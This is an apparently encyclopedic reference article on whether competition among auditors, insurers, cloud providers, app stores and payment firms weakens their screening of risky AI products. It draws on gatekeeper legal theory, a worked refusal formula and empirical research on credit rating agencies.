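# Competitive pressure on intermediaries that could act as AI safety gatekeepers

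## How an intermediary can stop a risky AI deployment

A gatekeeper is a private firm that can prevent harm by withholding a service, approval or access that another firm needs. Auditors, insurers, cloud providers, app stores, model marketplaces and payment firms can all act as gatekeepers for AI, because each can turn away businesses that depend on it to develop or deploy AI products. A gatekeeper that does this loses a paying client, who may go to a rival. Scholars have studied this problem for decades in credit rating, accounting and inspection, but it is newer in AI and there is less evidence on it.

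The voice company ElevenLabs is a convenient example because its product depends on so many other firms. It sells software that generates speech, clones voices and runs "voice agents", programs that hold spoken conversations with a business's customers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company gave these agents a certificate called AIUC-1 after 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories, which made it possible to insure them. ElevenLabs rents machines to train and run its voice models under a multi-year agreement that Google Cloud (2026) announced in February, and it also sells through Google Cloud's marketplace. Apple's App Store carries its phone app for people who make online videos. Stripe handles its card payments, subscriptions and payouts to the voice actors who license their voices, and puts ElevenLabs' annual recurring revenue at more than $500 million.

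Scammers have already used AI-generated voices to impersonate family members in distress, according to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which found that four of the six companies it examined did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that ElevenLabs was one of the four, and that testers could clone an employee's voice from existing audio just by ticking a box or making a similar declaration that they had the right to do so. That was in March 2025, and ElevenLabs may well have tightened its checks since.

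Suppose each of these suppliers decided the risk was too high. If the certifier refused, ElevenLabs would lose the certificate and the insurance that depends on it, but its service would keep running. If the insurer refused, ElevenLabs or the businesses using the voice agent would have to cover the cost of its mistakes, and the more cautious businesses would presumably wait. If Google Cloud refused, the effect would be much faster, since the models running on its machines would be unavailable until ElevenLabs moved them elsewhere. Apple could keep new iPhone users from installing the app, but this would barely affect a bank that uses voice agents for customer support. Without Stripe, ElevenLabs could not charge cards or pay its voice actors until it connected another payment processor.

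An intermediary's refusal can do anything from discouraging a few buyers to shutting the product down for a while. In nearly every case, the effect lasts only until the client finds another intermediary.

### Kraakman's conditions

The legal theory behind such refusals comes largely from Reinier Kraakman, a Harvard law professor. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for a wrong they might have prevented but neither committed nor mainly benefited from. Leading examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. The state cannot watch every wrongdoer, so it puts pressure on wrongdoers' business contacts, a strategy Kraakman described as third-party enforcement. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) wrote that these contacts' chief tool is the power to withhold goods or services from a party whose conduct looks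 risky.

Kraakman set four conditions for using gatekeepers this way, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes and applies to the internet. The misconduct has to be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer must be unable to deter it. Private gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to step in. They must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer would prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers. Finally, legal rules must be able to get them to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman wrote these as tests for imposing legal liability, but they are just as useful for judging a gatekeeper that screens voluntarily. (Screening here means checking a client or a product and refusing it, or setting conditions, when the risk is too high.)

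Voice cloning meets the condition about penalties fairly easily. Zittrain observes that the internet lets people do substantial harm at a distance while remaining hard to identify, and a scammer whom the police find may have no money to pay damages. The developer is easier to find, but in the research that Kraakman surveys, a party that could never pay for the damage it might cause has too little incentive to take care. That research mostly concerns employees and thinly capitalised firms, but it seems to apply also to a small AI developer whose product could do more harm than the whole company is worth.

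Gatekeepers vary greatly in how much reason they have to act without legal pressure. An insurer pays for the losses it covers, so it has some reason to care even if no law requires it to. A payment processor loses little when a customer of its customer defrauds someone over the phone. The law can also discourage screening, and Zittrain gives an early example. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a defamatory newsletter because the court considered it a passive distributor. Four years later another court held its competitor Prodigy to the much heavier responsibility of a publisher, because Prodigy had undertaken to screen out objectionable material. That court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to screen less, and thought the choice would depend on whether customers would pay enough extra for filtering to cover the added liability. Congress overrode the Prodigy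 decision in 1996. Efforts to make AI intermediaries examine their clients more closely face the same problem, because a firm may be easier to blame if it has examined its clients.

How easily a gatekeeper can detect a problem depends on how closely it works with the client. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who know their clients well enough to monitor and influence them in detail, and "whistleblowers", who report what they find to the authorities. An auditor with access to a developer's internal records can be a chaperone. Payment firms mostly see transactions and app store reviewers see the app, so they are closer to bouncers. A bouncer can enforce a rule such as "no anonymous accounts" far more easily than it can judge whether a voice model is safe.

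Competition matters most for the remaining condition, reliable prevention. Kraakman notes that the success of gatekeeping, especially against intentional misconduct, depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers". A client can do this by finding another supplier or by rearranging its business so that it needs none. The latter happened with file sharing, where Zittrain describes newer peer-to-peer systems that had no central website left to shut down. Someone who runs a downloaded voice model on a home computer likewise needs neither a cloud account nor a store listing. Stronger standards among gatekeepers would not stop that person, but they could do a lot to stop a client that merely switches suppliers.

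Andrew Tuch, a law professor, questioned the theory's practical use in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017). He argued that the case for gatekeeper liability depends on many complex conditions that are hard to establish, since it has to deter wrongdoing more cheaply than liability on the individuals and companies directly responsible. Gatekeepers can also refuse legitimate products by mistake. For example, a crude rule against voice cloning could block an app that helps people who have lost their speech. Kraakman took the burden on innocent third parties into account, and Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticized traditional theories for paying little attention to the rights of people subject to gatekeepers' power.

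### Opinions, losses and access

Definitions of "gatekeeper" vary in breadth. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, starts from financial markets, where the auditor is the standard example, and extends the idea to firms that monitor or certify AI compliance. The legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, whom Langenbucher cites, went much further and counted anyone who sells something a client needs to enter a market or carry on an activity, including internet providers and handgun manufacturers. Only a definition as broad as Hamdani's covers a cloud provider or a payment firm. But it groups businesses with very different reasons to refuse a client, so it helps to sort them by what they sell.

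Auditors, evaluators and certifiers sell an opinion. Auditors examine a company's practices and records, evaluators test how a model behaves, and certifiers state that a system meets a published standard, though in practice one firm may do all three. The developer usually pays for the opinion, but the people who rely on it are mostly outside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside checks on the developers of the most capable models, arguing that companies should not be "grading their own homework". It lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need a reliable way to verify that promised safeguards exist. When the opinion is wrong, the people who trusted it bear the loss, along with bystanders who never saw it. The auditor has already collected its fee and suffers only if someone traces the failure to its work and then sues it or stops trusting it.

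An insurer that misjudges an AI developer pays the resulting claims up to the policy limit, which gives it a direct financial reason to be careful that an auditor lacks. The insured business's customers may rely on the policy as a sign that somebody will pay if things go wrong, but victims bear any losses it does not cover. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI systems, expects insurers to act as private regulators that audit AI systems and refuse to cover unsafe designs or charge prohibitive premiums for them. It also concedes that insurers currently struggle to price AI risks because the systems are opaque and unpredictable. This limits their ability to screen out dangerous developers, despite their financial reason to do so.

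Cloud providers, app stores, model marketplaces and payment firms sell access to machines, distribution or payment processing, and any safety check is incidental to that sale. Their clients rely on the service to keep working, and the public relies only loosely on the provider's judgment. A phone owner may take a store listing as a sign that somebody checked the app, but hardly anyone decides whether to trust a phone call based on which company rents out the servers. If an access provider lets a dangerous product through, most of the harm falls on strangers. Regulators have still noticed how much leverage these firms have. Rory Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how American regulators make large firms write inspection rights into their contracts with third parties and then pressure or punish any that break the rules. Van Loo thinks this could help regulators short of resources,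 but also sees a danger of unaccountable private authority.

One deal can involve several of these firms at once. Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* describes the lawyers, bankers and accountants working on the same transaction as an "interlocking web of protection" against securities fraud. That protection may be weaker than the number of gatekeepers suggests. In the ElevenLabs case, the insurance relies on the certifier's tests, so the insurer would probably miss any important problem that the tests missed. The risks ElevenLabs names when it explains the certificate, such as invented answers, unauthorised actions and leaked data, also mainly concern the businesses that deploy voice agents, while a person whose voice a scammer has copied is not a party to any of these contracts.

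### What competition for clients does

Gatekeepers are traditionally trusted because of their reputational capital, the future profit they would lose if buyers or the public stopped trusting their approvals. An audit firm with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk all that income to please one of them. Langenbucher describes how this incentive can fail. Outsiders may be unable to tell, even afterwards, that the gatekeeper failed. One client's fees may come to outweigh the rest of the business, and a firm or partner about to leave the business has little future income to protect. Most specialist AI auditors are also new and have hardly any reputation to lose, which in Langenbucher's view gives them a rational incentive to issue overly positive certificates. This is a theoretical prediction rather than a finding about how these firms behave.

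The pressure is stronger under the client-pays model, in which the party being checked chooses and pays the checker. That party can end the relationship and has the most to gain from a lenient result. Credit rating agencies worked this way before their failures in the 2008 financial crisis, and Langenbucher notes that they still do. AI developers often have even more control over the checker, because they can decide not to have an audit at all unless one of the few laws requiring one applies.

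When gatekeepers compete, a client can shop among them for one that will approve it. For example, a developer might fail one certifier's tests, pass a second certifier's easier tests, and advertise only the certificate it gets. Both certifiers may have applied their own standards honestly, but the developer needed only one approval, and buyers who see the certificate can't know about the earlier failure.

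A gatekeeper caters when it loosens its own standard to win or keep clients. This can start before any client has left, because the threat of leaving is enough. It doesn't require a bribe or a forged report. Langenbucher writes that it can be rational for gatekeepers to market themselves as flexibly accommodating management. Shopping and catering can both end in a false clearance, meaning approval of a client or product that fails the standard the gatekeeper says it applies. Outsiders will find the two hard to tell apart, because they see only a risky product with a certificate. A gatekeeper that never caters may still protect nobody, because it can lose every difficult client to one that does.

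More competition for clients does not necessarily weaken screening. Its effect depends on whether the gatekeeper expects to lose more by refusing a client or by accepting it. An insurer that accepts a developer its rival turned away must also cover that developer's claims. A certifier with strict standards may win business because of them, if the insurers and large customers who read its certificates can recognize the strictness and care about it. A client that has built its whole product around one cloud provider's machines may need months to move, even when many other providers want its business.

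## When refusing a client pays

A short formula makes the gatekeeper's choice easier to examine. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from no published paper, although economists' models of credit rating contain most of its parts. A gatekeeper that cares only about its own profit refuses a client when

*s* × *F* < *p* × *d* × (*R* + *L*)

The left side is the expected cost of refusing. *F* is the value of the client's business, minus the value of any client that would take its place, and *s* is the chance that the refused client finds another gatekeeper to approve it. The right side is the expected cost of approving a client that should have failed. *p* is the chance that the product does visible harm, and *d* is the chance that somebody traces the harm to the gatekeeper. *R* is the reputational capital the gatekeeper would then lose, and *L* is its legal liability.

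The formula assumes that a client fixes the fault and stays if no other gatekeeper would approve it, so a gatekeeper without rivals loses nothing by refusing. If each of *n* rivals would independently approve the client with probability *a*, the probability that they all refuse is (1 − *a*)^*n*, so *s* = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*.

### A worked example

Suppose a certifier finds a serious fault in a voice agent. The client's business is worth $10 million, and each rival has a 20% chance of approving the product anyway. The certifier puts the chance of visible harm at 5%. If harm occurs, there is a 50% chance that someone traces it back to the certifier, which would then lose $100 million in reputation and liability combined. Approving the product therefore has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $2.5 million. The expected cost of refusing depends on the number of rivals.

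| Rivals | Chance that a rival approves the client | Expected cost of refusing | More profitable choice | *R* + *L* above which refusing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | Refuse | $0 |
| 1 | 20% | $2.0m | Refuse | $80m |
| 2 | 36% | $3.6m | Clear | $144m |
| 4 | 59% | $5.9m | Clear | $236m |
| 10 | 89% | $8.9m | Clear | $357m |

Clearing the client becomes cheaper than refusing once there is a second rival, and with four rivals refusing costs more than twice as much as clearing. The only change is that the client has more places to try. The voice agent is no safer than before, and none of the rivals is laxer than the single rival in the second row.

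These numbers are invented, and a real certifier would struggle to estimate most of them. If the chance of harm were 10%, clearing would cost $5 million, and the certifier would still refuse with two rivals but not with four. So the formula is probably most useful for finding which uncertain number the decision depends on.

Refusing also achieves less when there are more rivals. With four, there is a 59% chance that at least one will approve the faulty product after the certifier refuses. The certifier would give up an expected $5.9 million for a 41% chance that the client fixes the fault.

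### When the assumptions fail

Assuming that a client with no other provider will stay after being refused overstates a monopoly's incentive to refuse. An AI developer that fails a voluntary audit can often go without one. If there is a 30% chance of that, a certifier with no rivals expects to lose $3 million by refusing, which is more than clearing the client would cost it. The assumption is more realistic for a cloud provider, because a developer can't go without computing power so easily.

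Rivals' decisions are also unlikely to be independent. If every certifier runs the same public test, a client that fails it once will probably fail it elsewhere, so extra certifiers barely raise *s*. A rival that hears about the earlier refusal may also examine the client more closely.

But the rivals are all making the same calculation. They all refuse if each expects the others to refuse, because *s* is then zero, and they all approve if each expects the others to approve, because refusing then costs the full $10 million. Either situation can persist, but universal refusal becomes harder to sustain as the number of rivals grows. With one rival, the certifier keeps refusing as long as it thinks the rival has less than a 25% chance of approving the client. That limit falls to about 7% for each rival when there are four, and below 3% when there are ten.

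The example also held *R* + *L* at $100 million while the number of rivals grew, which is probably too optimistic because competition tends to reduce the future profits that *R* stands for. Suppose *R* was $80 million of reputation and *L* was $20 million of liability, and four rivals cut future profits in half. Clearing then costs $1.5 million and refusing costs $5.9 million.

But the same competition would presumably make this client less valuable too. If *F* also halves, refusing costs about $3 million, and the certifier still clears the product. If both *F* and *R* fall to a tenth of their original size, the certifier goes back to refusing, because refusing costs $0.59 million and clearing costs $0.70 million, most of it liability. A firm that earns almost nothing from a client has little reason to risk a lawsuit for it, provided the firm could pay the damages.

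Many gatekeepers could not cover the full harm. *R* + *L* cannot exceed what the gatekeeper has to lose, so once the harm is larger than its assets, including its future profits, further harm does not increase the right side of the formula. A certifier worth $30 million in total risks at most $0.75 million in expectation by clearing the voice agent, whether the harm would be $50 million or $5 billion. It would therefore clear the product even if it had only one rival.

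This problem is worst for rare disasters. A 0.1% chance of $10 billion in harm is an expected loss to society of $10 million. A gatekeeper with $100 million to lose and a 50% chance of taking the blame would have an expected loss of only $50,000.

### What models of credit rating add

Most formal work on competing gatekeepers concerns credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to default. *Credit rating industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) surveys this work and gives the basic condition that certification works only if the certifier's reputation is worth more to it than what it gains from a false certificate. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about the people who read the ratings.

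*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models a market in which some of those readers are naive. An agency posts its fee, studies an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, and proposes a rating. Its information is imperfect but better than a coin toss. The issuer, the company selling the investment, sees the rating and pays only if it wants to publish it. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while "trusting" investors take ratings at face value. If the investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, and they ignore a liar's ratings from then on. The paper calls this last assumption "somewhat extreme", and it probably makes agencies look better disciplined than they are in practice.

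Issuers in this model don't pay for bad ratings, so even an agency with no competitors inflates its ratings whenever its fee exceeds the reputational loss it expects. In the refusal formula, *s* is always 1 here, because an issuer never stays with an agency that gives it a bad rating. Trusting investors overpay for investments with inflated ratings, which lets the agency charge more, so having more of these investors increases the temptation to inflate. Bolton and colleagues expect more rating inflation in booms, when investors are more trusting and the agency is less likely to be caught, and for large or repeat issuers, whose business is worth more.

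With a second agency in the market, each agency earns less by inflating, because a second good rating is worth less to the issuer than the first. Each also has less future profit to protect. In a two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out. An agency is honest in the first period only if it gives more weight to profits in the second, whether there is one agency or two. The case above where *F* and *R* shrink together is similar.

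Issuers can still shop for the better rating, which does damage even if both agencies are honest. If each agency is independently right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating from one agency, but a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two. Trusting investors then overpay, and sophisticated investors may stay out because the issuer has set the price too high for them. Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one honest agency produces more total benefit for investors, issuers and agencies than two honest ones.

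Competition can still produce a better outcome in their model, because two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. But this case arises only when few investors are trusting, and it is more likely when the second rating adds little information. The model also leaves out bystanders, such as people whose voices scammers have cloned, who can't withhold a purchase because they were never customers.

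In Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model of ratings shopping, as Bolton and colleagues describe it, agencies truthfully report what they find, but noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop for a good rating and take advantage of naive investors. This matters most for complex products, which are harder to judge. Suppose five honest gatekeepers each independently pass a faulty product 2% of the time. The chance that at least one passes it is about 10%. If the product is harder to judge and each is wrong 20% of the time, the chance is 67%, and at 40% it is 92%. Two honest evaluators testing a general-purpose AI model with different methods could easily disagree this much, and punishing dishonest evaluators would not prevent it.

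Secrecy about failed attempts at certification makes this worse. Bolton and colleagues also summarize a model by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole in which sellers may approach the strictest certifier first if buyers won't find out about a failure.

### Reputation over time

A good reputation does not always make a gatekeeper more careful. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) found that concern for reputation is enough to discipline a rating agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough. According to Bolton and colleagues, this can produce cycles in which the agency builds up its reputation by reporting accurately, then uses up that reputation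 by selling inflated ratings.

Their model has only one agency, so competition does not cause the cycles. The model does suggest that *R* should include business outside AI. A large accounting firm that certifies a dangerous model might lose clients who have never bought an AI audit, whereas a firm that only certifies AI has no such income to protect. This only helps if the accounting firm's other clients hear about the failure and care.

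A certifier's incentive to refuse a client also depends on the wider market. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that the value of reputation depends on fee income, default probabilities, competition for analysts and expectations about the future, all of which vary between booms and slumps. A fast-growing AI market could make a certifier more or less willing to refuse a client. If it expects years of growth, it has a lot of future business to protect, but large fees and a low apparent chance of harm make it more tempting to accept today's client. In the two-period model of Bolton and colleagues, honesty is most likely at the start of a boom and least likely near its end, when little future profit remains.

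Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether having clients pay is the main problem. In Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies*, reputation does keep ratings sound, though some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy. Cole and Cooley blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than who pays for them.

Jeon and Lovo describe a similar idea, the "regulatory licence" view. If rules make it cheaper for investors to hold highly rated bonds, issuers will pay for a high rating even if nobody believes it. An agency then has little need for a good reputation as long as regulators continue to recognize it, and agencies compete to sell the easiest approval. Jeon and Lovo think that both this view and the traditional one, in which agencies sell their credibility, are partly true.

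The disagreement matters for AI because a law that requires a certificate would create demand for certificates whether or not buyers trust them. *R* would then consist mostly of the risk of losing official recognition. A serious threat to withdraw recognition could make *R* very large, but *R* could be close to zero if the regulator never acts on it.

### When competition rewards strictness

The opposite result appears when customers can judge quality for themselves. In Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002), customers pay in advance, see only their own results, and can switch firms freely. Some firms are inept and always make little effort, while others choose how hard to work. Customers can tell these types apart only by results, and even a hard-working firm sometimes produces bad results by chance.

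A monopoly in this setting cannot keep up its effort forever, an argument Hörner takes from the economist Bengt Holmström. If the firm always worked hard, its customers would eventually become convinced that it was good and would blame any bad result on luck. The firm would then reduce its effort, because doing so would lose it little revenue.

Competition fixes this because customers compare firms, and even a firm that seems good can lose them to a rival that seems better. In the equilibrium Hörner focuses on, customers leave a firm after a single bad result, and only firms that have never disappointed anyone stay in business. This gives firms a very strong reason to work hard, but it also drives out some good firms that were unlucky.

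In Hörner's model, the threat of losing customers keeps firms working hard. When an AI developer pays its certifier, the same threat would push the certifier to relax its tests, because the developer sees a strict test as a bad result. Hörner's logic fits better when the people at risk choose the gatekeeper, as when a bank that would have to pay for a voice agent's mistakes accepts certificates only from firms it trusts.

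But even the bank would have trouble noticing failures. In the worked example, only one in 40 false clearances leads to harm that someone traces to the certifier, whereas customers in Hörner's model see every result they pay for.

If buyers do notice, rivals can increase *R* even while reducing profits. Suppose a sole certifier has $200 million in future profits but would lose only 20% of them after a scandal, because buyers have no other certificate to ask for. Its reputational loss is $40 million. With four rivals, it might have only $80 million in future profits but lose 90% of them, or $72 million, because buyers could easily go elsewhere. With another $20 million in liability, the expected cost of clearing the voice agent would be $2.3 million, still well below the $5.9 million cost of refusing. Refusing would pay only if strictness also brought in new clients, lowering *F*.

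Competition also encouraged honesty in a 2007 model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, in which banks advise uninformed investors about the products the banks sell. The banks needed to differentiate their products, so competition reduced their incentive to oversell. Bolton and colleagues explain that competition does not have this effect on credit ratings, partly because an issuer may buy ratings from both agencies, so the agencies are not always substitutes. Trusting investors also give agencies an incentive to inflate ratings, whether there is one agency or two.

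*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) warns that private regulators that sell their services to AI companies may help those companies cheat on the government's goals. It also suggests that these regulators have a reason to monitor their competitors and might try to gain market share by exposing any that cheat. Such exposure would raise *d* in the refusal formula. The paper treats high switching costs as a problem because the threat of switching keeps regulators competitive. That may be right for price and service, but lower switching costs also raise *s*, which could weaken screening unless rivals or the government reliably catch false clearances.

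*Both eyes open* (2023) presents a formal model of such a market, in which each AI company must choose one of the available private regulators and the government sets those regulators' incentives. A company can still look for a lenient regulator, so a lot depends on what the government rewards.

### When more competition weakens or strengthens screening

More competition weakens screening when it raises the cost of refusing by more than it raises the cost of a false clearance. This is likely when:

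- clients choose and pay the gatekeeper, can switch cheaply, and can hide earlier refusals
- the product is hard to judge or rivals use different tests, so that trying again has a good chance of success
- most people who rely on the approval take it at face value, or need it only to satisfy a rule
- new rivals reduce the gatekeeper's future profits but leave its largest clients as valuable as before

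It makes little difference when:

- clients cannot realistically move, or would go without approval anyway
- all gatekeepers apply the same test with the same strictness, or share their refusals and act on them
- the gatekeeper has a queue of equally valuable clients, so *F* is close to zero
- a false clearance would cost more than the client's entire business is worth, as it would in the worked example if *R* + *L* were above $400 million
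- the gatekeeper has so little to lose that it would clear the client even with one rival

More competition strengthens screening when it does enough of the following to outweigh any rise in *s*:

- it lets the people who would suffer the harm choose among gatekeepers, recognize failures and leave
- it gives rivals a reason to find and publicize one another's false clearances
- it allows a strict gatekeeper to attract enough new business to replace the clients it refuses

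## What credit rating agencies did when competition grew

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The usual scale runs from AAA, the safest grade, down to D for default. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative grade", or junk. Companies pay for ratings because a good one lets them borrow more cheaply, while investors read the ratings for free. Regulation also adds to the demand for ratings. During the period most of the research covers, American banks and insurers needed more capital to hold lower-rated bonds, and many pension and money market funds could hold only investment-grade ones.

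The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides which agencies' ratings count for such rules. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) reviews a study by Kisgen and Strahan of the SEC's 2003 recognition of the Canadian agency DBRS. Borrowing costs fell for companies that DBRS had already rated higher than Moody's and S&P, the two largest agencies, had, especially for companies near the investment-grade line. Borrowing costs did not change for companies that DBRS had rated the same or lower. If recognition had made investors trust DBRS more, its low ratings should have mattered more too. The companies with higher DBRS ratings were therefore apparently benefiting from a rating that satisfied a rule, as the "regulatory licence" view predicts.

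### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Moody's and S&P had long dominated American bond ratings when a third agency, Fitch, began to expand through mergers in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006 in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

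In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this uneven growth to test whether ratings by Moody's and S&P changed more in the industries where Fitch gained more market share. Their data covered 1995 to 2006 and included about 1.1 million bond ratings, which they used to measure market shares.

Company ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A gain of 14 percentage points, one standard deviation, was associated with ratings 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step, such as from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the estimate fell to about one company in nine. The effect was larger for companies with a lot of debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

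The ratings also became less informative to investors. Bond buyers demand a higher yield from a riskier borrower, so yields are a separate measure of risk. Becker and Milbourn compared industries and years in which Fitch had a 13% market share with those in which it had 31%. The link between ratings and yields was about a third weaker at the higher share.

The most striking result is that ratings predicted default less well when Fitch's share was higher. Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years at the lower Fitch share, but only 2.2 times as likely at the higher share. This comparison does not adjust for year or industry, and the published coefficients imply that most of the change came from speculative-grade companies. Their default rate fell from about 2.4% to 1.0%, while the investment-grade rate rose from about 0.3%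 to 0.5%. Fitch's share was rising over time, so some of this change may reflect years in which fewer weak companies failed. With adjustments for year, industry and company finances, the predictive power of ratings still fell by almost two-thirds. But that estimate depends on fewer than 200 defaults, and in the most demanding version it is only weakly significant.

Ratings shopping probably cannot explain these results. Moody's and S&P rated practically every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not suppress a rating it disliked by withholding the fee. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition from Fitch reduced the future profits that had given Moody's and S&P a reason to protect their reputations.

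### The challenge to the Fitch study

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the same rise in Fitch's share and concluded that it had not inflated ratings. They argued that unobserved features of an industry could both attract Fitch and raise ratings. Once they controlled for these features, the relation between Fitch's share and rating levels disappeared.

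Becker and Milbourn had anticipated part of this objection. They controlled for permanent differences between industries and found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's borrowing or profitability. They also replaced Fitch's actual share with a prediction based only on its share in 1995, and the effect became larger. That test is weaker than it seems, because Fitch started out strong in certain industries, such as finance, and the prediction would also pick up any drift in their ratings that had another cause. Becker and Milbourn advised against reading much into the size of these estimates.

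Bae, Kang and Wang show that the rise in rating levels depends on how researchers handle differences between industries. Fitch's growth is therefore weak evidence that competition inflated American corporate ratings. But their study is not good evidence that competition is harmless, because its main result concerns the level of ratings, and Becker and Milbourn also found that ratings had become less informative.

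Evidence from other countries mostly supports Becker and Milbourn. In *Does competition affect ratings quality?*, Bae, Driss and Roberts (2019) studied Canada, where DBRS was the local agency and S&P the larger rival. As competition from S&P increased, DBRS's ratings became more favourable and less informative. Bae was also the lead author of the American study that challenged Becker and Milbourn, so the difference between the two results is hard to attribute to researchers favouring one conclusion.

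*Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) examined companies in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. When S&P's regional market share rose by one standard deviation, its ratings later fell by about 0.6 steps in the United States and 1.3 steps elsewhere. Japan provided a better test of cause and effect, because in 2007 the SEC recognised a Japanese agency under a new American law unrelated to how strictly agencies rated Japanese companies. The global agencies lost market share in Japan, and their ratings of Japanese companies became more generous relative to those of other companies in the region.

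But stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Defaults did not rise while agencies tightened their ratings, and companies rated lower than their finances predicted went on to borrow less. An agency with a secure market position may be too harsh, since investors rarely punish it for harshness.

### Structured products before 2008

The evidence against competition is stronger for structured products. These include mortgage-backed securities, which pass on the payments from a pool of home loans, and collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle many debts and divide the income into layers called tranches. The AAA tranche gets paid first, and the lowest tranche absorbs the first losses. Investors accept the lowest yields on AAA tranches, so a bank assembling a CDO wants that tranche to be as large as possible. An agency can therefore inflate its rating by allowing a larger AAA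 tranche.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the ratings one leading agency gave to 916 CDOs with the output of the agency's own model. The agency frequently allowed a larger AAA tranche than its model implied. According to Griffin and Tang (2009), an earlier draft of the same paper, 84% of the adjustments were in the issuer's favour, and they added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. In the fifth of deals where the model produced the smallest AAA tranches, the model's figure was 42.6% and the agency's was 69.4%. Where the model produced the largest AAA tranches, the agency made almost no adjustment.

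Analysts can have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an unusually capable manager or extra insurance. Griffin and Tang tested these explanations and found that they accounted for very little of the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, the opposite of what we would expect if the analysts had been adding useful information.

That study did not show that competition caused the adjustments. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) came closer by comparing the assumptions Moody's and S&P made about the same deals. If issuers shop for ratings but agencies do not cater to them, a deal with two AAA ratings should be safer than a deal with one, because two agencies have rated it AAA without loosening their standards.

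Investors seem to have believed this. Across 2,790 CDOs, they accepted yields about 0.05 percentage points lower when both agencies had rated the deal. Griffin and colleagues estimate that a slightly smaller difference would add about $1.5 million to the price of a typical AAA tranche, roughly three times what S&P charged to rate it. But after allowing for age, collateral and initial yield, the odds of default for a CDO with only one of the two ratings were a little over a third of those for a CDO with both. Only about 11% of deals had a single rating, so those deals may have been unusual in ways these controls missed.

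Griffin and colleagues found more direct evidence of catering in 716 CDOs for which they had inputs from both Moody's and S&P. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57%. Yet the agencies nearly always agreed on which tranches deserved AAA. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P adjusted its figure upwards by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions about the underlying debts were more lenient, Moody's moved towards S&P by about half as much.

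Both agencies later made deeper downgrades to the deals whose ratings they had adjusted more. If they had adjusted those ratings because they reasonably changed their minds after learning that a competitor disagreed, the ratings should have held up. S&P also downgraded a deal further than Moody's did if S&P had originally considered its collateral riskier, so S&P's first assessment had been useful, and it had set that assessment aside when it could win business.

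Two former Moody's managers described this pressure to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the team rating one type of CDO, said he had been able to refuse only one especially questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and came back with the two AAA ratings it needed. Gary Witt said that banks readily threatened to drop an agency from a deal to get their way on a disputed point. Before the post-crisis reforms, a bank could also pay a small fee to break its contract with an agency and keep the unwanted rating secret.

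Large issuers got particularly favorable ratings. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found that mortgage-backed securities from large issuers lost more value than similar ones from small issuers, mainly among deals sold in 2004–2006. In a companion paper, *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (2010), He and colleagues found that large issuers also got AAA ratings for a greater part of each deal. Buyers partly accounted for this by demanding higher yields from large issuers. In Griffin and colleagues' CDO data, however, yields at issue did not reflect the agencies' adjustments at all. Buyers of these more complex products seem to have been more like the "trusting" investors in the economic models.

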